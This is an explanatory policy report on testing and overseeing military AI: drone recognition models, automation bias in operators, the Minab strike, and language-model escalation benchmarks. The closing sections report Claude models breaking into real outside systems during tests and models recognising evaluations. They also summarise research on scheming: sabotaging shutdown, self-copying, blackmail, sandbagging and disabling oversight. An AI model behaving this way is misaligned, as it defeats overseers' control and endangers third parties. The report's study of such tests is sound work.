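In 2022, before the Defense Department last revised its autonomous weapons policy, Gregory Allen warned in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that requiring a new senior review for every retraining could become an "insurmountable" barrier. He proposed that officials approve the process for collecting new training data and testing updates, and list which new features would require another review. He compared this to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

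The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does something similar for medical devices. A company that wants to sell an AI-enabled scanner can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the tests. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

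The drone certificate described earlier would lapse whenever the model changed. With a change plan, it could remain valid after some updates. The limits in this example are invented.

| Change | What the Army must do |
|---|---|
| Retraining with new pictures of approved target types | Run regression tests in all 11 approved conditions, then release in stages |
| Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to at most 0.95 | Measure the miss rate again |
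| Lowering the cut-off | Repeat the false-alarm trials and get a new certificate |
| Replacing the camera | Fly new trials in every condition and get a new certificate |
| Adding a type of target, or moving to terrain outside the envelope | Go back to the senior officials |

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. The test office would keep at least 2,995 pictures of different civilian vehicles from each of the 11 conditions, the number needed for a 0.1% limit. Even at 22 images per second, Model 4.3 could process all of them in about 25 minutes. The office would also need pictures of armoured vehicles to check for new misses, and it should add pictures of every mistake that troops report.

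Running both models on the same pictures makes small differences easier to detect, because the testers can set aside every picture on which the models agree. Suppose Model 4.3 wrongly flags 12 vehicles that Model 4.2 ignored, and correctly ignores 3 that Model 4.2 flagged. If the update were as likely to fix a mistake as to introduce one, at least 12 of these 15 disagreements would be new mistakes less than 2% of the time. The testers should therefore investigate, even if the total number of false alarms is still below the limit.

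Tests on stored pictures can't show how the model will handle a disguise that nobody has photographed, and a plan can't list every change in advance. The comparison with medicine is weakest here because tumours don't change their appearance in response to better scanners, and hospitals often learn from later tests whether a scanner was right.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from faults that the regression tests miss. The Army could first run Model 4.3 on unarmed drones over friendly roads while analysts check every vehicle it flags. If each drone passes 100 civilian vehicles an hour, ten drones will pass 2,995 in about three hours, though some will be repeats. One unit could then use the update in combat, with Model 4.2 ready to reinstall, before the rest of the Army received it. A mistake in the new model would then affect a few dozen drones instead of thousands.

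### Letting the approval run out

If approval expires automatically, whoever wants to keep using the weapon has to justify renewing it. Otherwise, approval lasts until somebody finds a reason to withdraw it, and the people best placed to find one are often those who most want to keep the weapon. A drone could enforce the expiry date by blocking attacks unless it carried a valid, digitally signed permit.

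The drone's two-year certificate would span 8 to 52 of Bendett's adaptation cycles. The miss rate won't stay valid for nearly that long, because enemy crews keep changing how they hide their tanks. The false-alarm rate for tractors probably stays valid for longer, because farmers don't try to make their tractors look like tanks, though they may cover them with nets in wartime. The two rates should therefore expire at different times, perhaps after three months for misses and a year for false alarms.

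An expiry date works only if officials enforce it, and the Pentagon abandoned its deadline for cluster munitions. If thousands of permits were about to expire during an offensive, a defence secretary would be under strong pressure to extend them all. A good rule would allow a short extension but require the secretary to report it to Congress, along with the latest test results.

### Watching the drone in use

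Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the directive requires a system for detecting changes in its surroundings, data and use. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a broader instruction on military software that took effect on 8 September. It requires each part of the Pentagon to keep checking its AI tools against performance benchmarks while they are in use, and to assess the risks of each use itself. Software teams that use AI must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code.

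The armour-hunting drone's log should include the image, score, cut-off and model version for each attack. It should also record the time, place and weather, whether the radio link was working, and each time an operator or the drone's own monitor stopped an attack. The log should count the vehicles the drone ignored as well, so that analysts can tell whether it made ten mistakes while passing 1,000 vehicles or 100,000.

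A rise in the error rate is fairly easy to detect when the results are checked. Factories have used the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, since the 1950s. The Army could apply it to unarmed drones that run the current model over friendly roads. Analysts would keep a running total, adding 1 for each false alarm and subtracting 1.8 for every 1,000 civilian vehicles. The 1.8 lies between the certified limit of 1 false alarm per 1,000 vehicles and the rate of 3 per 1,000 that they want to detect quickly. They would not let the total fall below zero, so that months of good results can't hide a sudden deterioration.

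If the analysts investigate whenever the total passes 5, a drone exactly at the certified limit will cause a needless investigation about once every 360,000 vehicles. They will notice a doubling of the drone's false-alarm rate after an average of about 10,800 vehicles, and a tripling after about 3,700.

Far fewer results can be checked in combat, because the drone destroys itself and smoke or trees may hide what it hit. Suppose drones make 300 attacks and later footage identifies the vehicle hit in 60 of them, including 3 civilian vehicles. The civilian share of all 300 could be anywhere from 1% to 81%, because the other 240 vehicles are unidentified. The 5% share among the 60 is not a reliable estimate for the rest, because scouts get their clearest footage over open ground, where the model can also most easily tell a tank from a lorry. Missed tanks are even harder to count, because the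 drone does not record them as tanks.

Analysts can still watch for indirect signs. If the drone flagged 2% of vehicles as tanks in May and 8% in June, either more tanks have arrived or the model has begun to mistake something else for tanks. The increase is a good reason to check the images, since the percentages alone can't show which explanation is right. Operators can also supply some of the missing answers. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that software sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so people have to double-check its choices. If somebody saves the choices they reject while the link works, analysts will have a record of errors with known answers.

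### A repository for near misses

The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's text of June 2026 would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For the drone, a near miss might be a dive at a bus that an operator called off two seconds before impact. Near misses are probably more common than deaths, and their outcome is known, so they could reveal a fault in the model before it killed anyone.

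The airline industry learned this from a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

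A weapons repository would need a similar separation. If reports went to the command trying to field drones quickly, or to officers who decide promotions, operators would have good reason not to file them. The operational test office could hold the reports if it had enough staff. Protection for honest mistakes should not extend to suspected war crimes, which need to be investigated. The reports should also reach every service that uses the same model, so that the Army does not repeat United's mistake of keeping a warning to itself.

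Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. A rise in reports may mean only that operators trust the reporting system more. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report dangers because they are on board, whereas a drone's operator may be 20 kilometres away and never see the bus. The repository would therefore have to collect the drones' logs automatically and use operators' reports to explain what the logs leave out, such as why somebody called off the dive.

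## Does human approval make up for an unreliable model?

A person who approves each strike may not catch the model's mistakes. In experiments, people rejected most wrong advice when they could check it against a picture in front of them, but accepted it about half the time when they had only a doubtful memory to go on. The common argument that human approval makes a bad test result tolerable therefore depends on how many of the model's mistakes, such as confusing tractors with tanks, the reviewers catch. A rule that relies on human approval needs its own tests to measure this.

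### How many mistakes must the reviewer catch?

Suppose the armour-hunting drone has a working radio link and sends a picture of each vehicle it flags to an operator, who approves or rejects the attack. It flies over the roads described earlier, where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military. The table assumes that the operator approves the attack on every military vehicle the model flags.

| Conditions | The model flags | Operator catches 90% of mistakes | Operator catches 50% of mistakes |
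|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 19 military, 20 civilian | 2 of 21 approved vehicles are civilian | 10 of 29 |
| Unfamiliar | 12 military, 98 civilian | 10 of 22 | 49 of 61 |

For 19 out of 20 approved vehicles to be military, the operator has to catch about 95% of the model's mistakes in familiar conditions and more than 99% in unfamiliar ones. The snow or netting that caused those mistakes will probably also make the operator's picture harder to read. If the enemy jams the link, the operator can't review the model's decisions at all.

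### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a bus because the model classified it as armour, and an error of omission by overlooking a tank because the model didn't flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it should be trusted.

A better model can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a research review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose developers cut the drone's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1%, but the operator relaxes and catches only 80% of the false alarms instead of 90%. The share of civilian vehicles approved for attack would stay at 0.2%.

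Time pressure and heavy workloads also strengthen the bias, because checking takes more effort than accepting. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often look plausible, so an operator may see no reason to check.

### Random advice about whether to kill

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight images for 0.65 seconds each. Every image was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

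In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. Participants in the first experiment were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot and 53.8% of the time after it disagreed. By these figures, people who had been right gave way to a wrong robot in about 53% of cases. Since the robot agreed half the time, its advice lowered average accuracy over all rounds to about 63%.

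The robot's manner made only a small difference. In the online experiment, people deferred to a robot that talked to them in 68.9% of cases and to one that displayed its answers in a text box in 65.1%.

Taking a second opinion is reasonable when you can't remember what you saw, and participants never learned which answers were right. Those in the online experiment rated the robots' ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. An operator who knew a drone's measured false-alarm rate might be more careful. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer more to a machine than to a confident colleague. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was nothing like real military target identification.

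### Aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answer 23% of the time. Some of those changes corrected a mistake, so this isn't an error rate.

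People with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

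Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust, is probably misleading. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials, and the published count is 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and the cadet sensibly kept it.

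The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though its advice was no more accurate. A certificate could likewise lead a drone operator to defer to the model more often, which would be reasonable inside the drone's operating envelope but dangerous outside it.

The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so the 8% may not apply to a tired officer on a night shift. Asking officers how much they trust the machine would not replace testing them, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals.

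The cadets and Holbrook's participants differed in training, but the tasks differed too. The cadets could look at the wings and tail again, while Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check. This is probably a large part of why the cadets did so much better.

### A Patriot crew with a minute to decide

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The usual practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier for the error to lead to an attack.

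In the Tornado's case, British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what appeared to be an approaching missile. They were free to hold fire, but had little evidence that the classification was wrong. The Patriot followed written rules, so people were deferring to machines in this way long before trained models reached the battlefield.

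### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies.

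At first, officials blamed old intelligence. They told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the law of war requires all feasible precautions and that using outdated data showed a failure to take them.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

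A third account appeared in September, when American media described the Pentagon investigators' findings. The Chinese news site Phoenix summarised it in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The school site had been listed as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence gaps.

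IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the review also cited cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. The headline overstates the reported findings, in which reliance on Maven was one of several causes.

These explanations could all be true, but the second and third are somewhat at odds. If the targeting platform was already warning staff about old intelligence, they had less reason to expect Maven to find it. Perhaps the warnings were in a different program, or there were so many that people stopped reading them. Reports also differ on how much the AI did. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets.

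David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike passed the human check that is supposed to make a weak system acceptable. A reviewer who saw only the database entry would have had to doubt the entry itself to reject the strike, and a second reviewer who saw the same information would probably have approved it too.

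Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, but it had still not published them by 26 November. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers were holding the findings until after the election on 3 November at the earliest. The press accounts don't establish how many people reviewed the target, how long they took, what they saw, or how many other proposed targets they rejected.

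The campaign's pace gives a rough idea of the workload. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Twenty people each working a 12-hour shift would have about 14 minutes of staff time per target. Planners may have approved many of the Iranian targets before the war, so this is not an estimate of the time anyone spent on the school. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small".

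### People make mistakes without AI too

Defenders of human review can reply that it still catches errors, and that a person working without the model would also make mistakes. The cadets resisted wrong advice far more often than they followed it. An operator may also notice things the model has no label for, such as children getting off a bus.

Unaided people have made fatal mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. According to TRT World, the CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered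 because the workforce was "spread thin". Minab may have been the same kind of failure, but with faster software.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis warned that AI which copies current military tasks could speed up such errors.

These are good reasons to keep the reviewer, but not to accept a worse model. A person and a model together can do worse than the person alone, as Holbrook's participants did with random advice. The Army can find out whether this is true of the armour-hunting drone only by measuring how the reviewer performs with and without the model.

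### Testing the operator and the drone together

Testers could show the same vehicles to operators working without the drone's advice, to the model alone, and to operators using the model. If operators wrongly approve more attacks on civilian vehicles with the advice than without it, the advice is doing harm. The operators should be ordinary soldiers using the real screens, several hours into a shift, with as many approval requests per hour as the Army expects in combat.

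The testers should also plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the operators catch. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 10% of planted errors, the testers need them to catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46. The errors should be spread over many operators, because 29 catches by one careful operator are little evidence of how the rest of the unit would perform.

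The choice of planted errors matters more than the number. A bus in an empty car park is too easy to spot. The testers should use mistakes that the model has made, along with out-of-date records, such as one listing a barracks that has since become a clinic. They should also keep the errors rare, because operators who expect one in every second picture will be unusually alert. In live operations, the software would have to stop any fake target that an operator approves from reaching a weapon. If nobody can guarantee that, planted errors should be used only in exercises.

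A minimum review time is easy to enforce but gives weak protection by itself. ARI proposes five seconds, which is less than Horowitz and Kahn allowed for recognising an aircraft. Holbrook's participants could look at the returned image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot. A better rule would tie the review time to a task, such as finding a recent image of the site and recording its date. In Minab, any clear image from the previous seven years should have shown the football pitch.

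Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in a study of healthy meal planning. But Holbrook's participants answered before the robot gave its advice, so answering first is evidently not enough to prevent overtrust. Answering first is still worth requiring in tests, because it lets testers count how often the advice led people to change a right answer to a wrong one.

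Finally, the Army should record how often operators overrule the drone and compare this with the error rate it expects. At the limits in the example certificate, about 60 in every 1,000 flagged vehicles would be civilian. If operators rejected only five of those 1,000, they would have approved at least 55 civilian vehicles as targets. A high rejection rate is harder to interpret, since the model may have become worse or the operators may have stopped trusting it. The Army shouldn't set a quota for rejections, because operators could meet it by rejecting vehicles at random.

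None of these counts shows what a strike hit. Lewis considers failing to check this the biggest risk, bigger than whether a human or a machine decides, because the military then can't learn from its mistakes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, wants grave civilian harm to trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. For the drone, the pause could last until its operators had passed the planted-error test again.

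Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Palantir now emphasises civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), so this would be a good moment for the Pentagon to ask for them. It could first require the approval screen to show the date of the newest image and any analyst's note about the site, including notes held in other databases.

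## What do tests show about AI models and escalation?

In simulated crises, language models have often recommended threats or force, and some have used nuclear weapons. But the results vary so much with the test set-up that no published score can show what a model would advise in a real crisis. The studies are more useful as a guide to what a military should measure before buying one.

Language models that could advise a headquarters are harder to evaluate than a drone's recognition model. Testers can check whether the drone's model has mislabelled a tractor as a tank, but experts may disagree about whether a language model gave bad advice when it recommended a blockade. Researchers therefore usually count how often a model chooses forceful actions, without judging which choices were right.

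### How a simulated crisis works

Researchers describe a crisis and tell a model to lead one of the countries or advise its leader. The model picks from a list of actions, which the researchers have ranked by severity. Some tests consist of single questions, while others run for several turns, and each choice changes the situation the model faces next.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and a separate language model summarised the consequences after each turn. The team tested five models in three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and ran each combination ten times.

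Every action counted towards an escalation score. A de-escalating action scored −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. A country that made one conciliatory gesture, one threatening display and one armed attack in the same turn would score 30. The researchers then averaged the eight countries' scores.

No model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. In the scenario without an incident, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02, a 156% increase (the paper gives 256%, which is the final score as a percentage of the first). A version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and once explained a nuclear attack with the words "We have it!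 Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while the standard GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never did.

A model's average escalation score can hide its worst behaviour. With no opening incident, the untrained GPT-4 made about 20 nuclear strikes per run and averaged 19.1 points. GPT-3.5 made about one per run but averaged 20.9, because it took so many smaller escalating steps. A buyer who compared only the averages would have preferred the untrained GPT-4.

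### Models and human experts

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the players or only for the team's decisions. The models also failed to reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

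Choosing from a fixed list makes a model's answers easy to count, but a real adviser would write in sentences. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models a version of the same crisis and let them write their advice freely. They ran 20 simulations per model, and in each they collected 20 answers and used a program to score how much every pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In a trial of the program, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping the form of the sentences gave 0.37.

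All five models had inconsistency scores high enough to suggest that their advice differed in substance between runs. The researchers then switched off the randomness in the models' word choice and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could alter the advice more than the randomness had. The score doesn't measure how dangerous the differences were. Two answers that propose different diplomatic meetings would count as inconsistent, though neither would start a war.

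### Real countries and 66,473 questions

Long games are slow to repeat whenever a company releases a new model, so CSIS and the company Scale AI built a test from single questions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They substituted different real countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. They ran the closed models five times and set the open models to give their most likely answer.

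The models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B, from China, and the smallest Llama model recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained. When the only choices were force or no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

The options offered to the models affected the results. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that favoured force for the United States and Britain, but it usually chose a threat of force when the researchers added that as a middle option. A test that omits moderate options can therefore overstate a model's tendency to favour force.

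### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

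| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because it combines accidental and deliberate all-out wars. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games, and in both it chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate. GPT-5.2's two were accidents according to the paper's main text, although some footnotes list them as its own choices.

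GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged it the most cautious of the three models. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

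None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

In August 2026 the CSIS and Scale AI team published a larger nuclear test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The team gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing forceful, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force.

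Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from the Chinese model ERNIE and 23% from GLM, also Chinese. Averaged over all the models, the combined share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real policy differences, since some nuclear states openly rely on early threats. In the 2025 benchmark, however, the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to use force. The two tests used different models and options, so neither can establish a general bias for or against a country.

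The models were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 42% of the prompts, DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could have received opposite advice. But Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

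### Launching in English but not in Japanese

The language of the prompt made a large difference in another study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Touchent asked nine models to advise "Alpha", the only country with nuclear weapons, on its last move against "Beta". A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent used four languages and three versions of the score, and ran each combination 30 times.

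When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, the figures were 93% and 17%. A Claude model had translated the prompts, so a subtle difference in the Japanese wording might have contributed to the gap. To check, Touchent kept the prompt in English, with Alpha winning, and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese.

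Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction contained no information about the crisis. A contractor who added a similar sentence to a military system might not think to retest the system. The language made little difference to GPT-5.2 and three other models, which launched in at least 83% of runs in every version.

### One model, very different results

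Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results are far apart.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons or advised their use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power over many turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power until a fixed final turn | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026) | Answer single questions about real nuclear-armed states | Under 2% of answers |
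| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move in a board game | 100% of runs |

A game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a question gives it only one, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. A supplier could still use the third row to describe GPT-5.2 as restrained, and a critic could use the fourth to call it reckless. A model's family is also a poor guide to its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86% of Payne's games, but an older Claude in Rivera's tests and a newer one in Jensen's never did.

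The rules of the games explain part of the difference. In Payne's simulation, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory, and a large enough gain wins. Touchent tells the model in the prompt that its leaders expect it to win, and launching is always the surest way to do so. People also do things in board games that they would never do in public office. But a ministry would want to know whether a model shows restraint when its instructions reward force, because real staffs are also under orders to win.

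Payne based his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so the models may have been imitating Cold War texts. He replies that a recognisable setting lets models use relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the three models behaved very differently with the same background. Those differences are good evidence that the setting did not fully determine the models' behaviour, but it may still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons.

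Fixed lists also leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues (2026) defend them by arguing that planners give leaders a few options to compare, and that a list lets researchers change one thing at a time. They also reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

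A more serious weakness is that none of the 2025 and 2026 studies gave the same test to people. The CSIS researchers explain that experts can disagree starkly, so a fair baseline would need answers from a wide range of them. That disagreement is still worth measuring. The models' inconsistency would be much less alarming if experienced officers also changed their minds on half of the questions, but a model that made a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers would be much more alarming if officers almost never did so in the same scenarios.

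Companies also replace models faster than researchers can study them. By December 2026, the leading companies were selling newer models than any in these tests. Jensen and colleagues (2025) kept most of their questions private so they could use them to test later models. The team published the 2026 questions, which lets others check the work but also lets developers train models on them. A military would therefore need its own private set of questions.

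### When the model knows that it is a test

A model can often detect that it is in a test from clues rarely found in real crises, such as countries called Alpha and Beta or a request to choose option A, B or C. The result will make the model look safer than it is if it acts more cautiously because it recognises the test, or more dangerous if it launches weapons freely because it treats the crisis as a game.

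Researchers have framed these tests in opposite ways. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Presenting it as a game removes these refusals, which are useful information for a buyer.

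Models have also made the opposite mistake of treating a real situation as a simulation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

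The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July and later replayed it. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. These incidents involved hacking rather than military advice, but they suggest that a label such as "this is real" or "this is an exercise" is a weak safeguard in a headquarters that uses the same software for exercises and real operations.

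A model might also deliberately hide its behaviour from testers. Pistillo and Stix (2025) call this *scheming* in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research. A scheming model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, while concealing its abilities or aims. Pistillo and Stix cite controlled simulations in which models tried to sabotage their own shutdown, copy themselves to another server or blackmail people. They expect future models will plausibly become better at recognising evaluations.

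The Pentagon already requires AI to be "reliable" and "governable", meaning that it does what it should and that people can switch it off. Pistillo and Stix propose to test the first requirement with scheming evaluations, in which testers would check whether a model lies, deliberately does badly in tests, sabotages its task, cheats on its score, disables its oversight, copies itself, gives itself extra access or secretly leaks information. For the second, they would add control evaluations, in which testers attack the safeguards meant to contain a misbehaving model.

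The tests would begin in a controlled setting, then move to realistic ones, at first with unclassified information and little at stake. If a model did something worrying in the realistic tests, it would go back to the controlled setting. The Pentagon could write expected results into its contracts for prototypes and buy the finished product only if the model met them. It had signed prototype contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in mid-2025.

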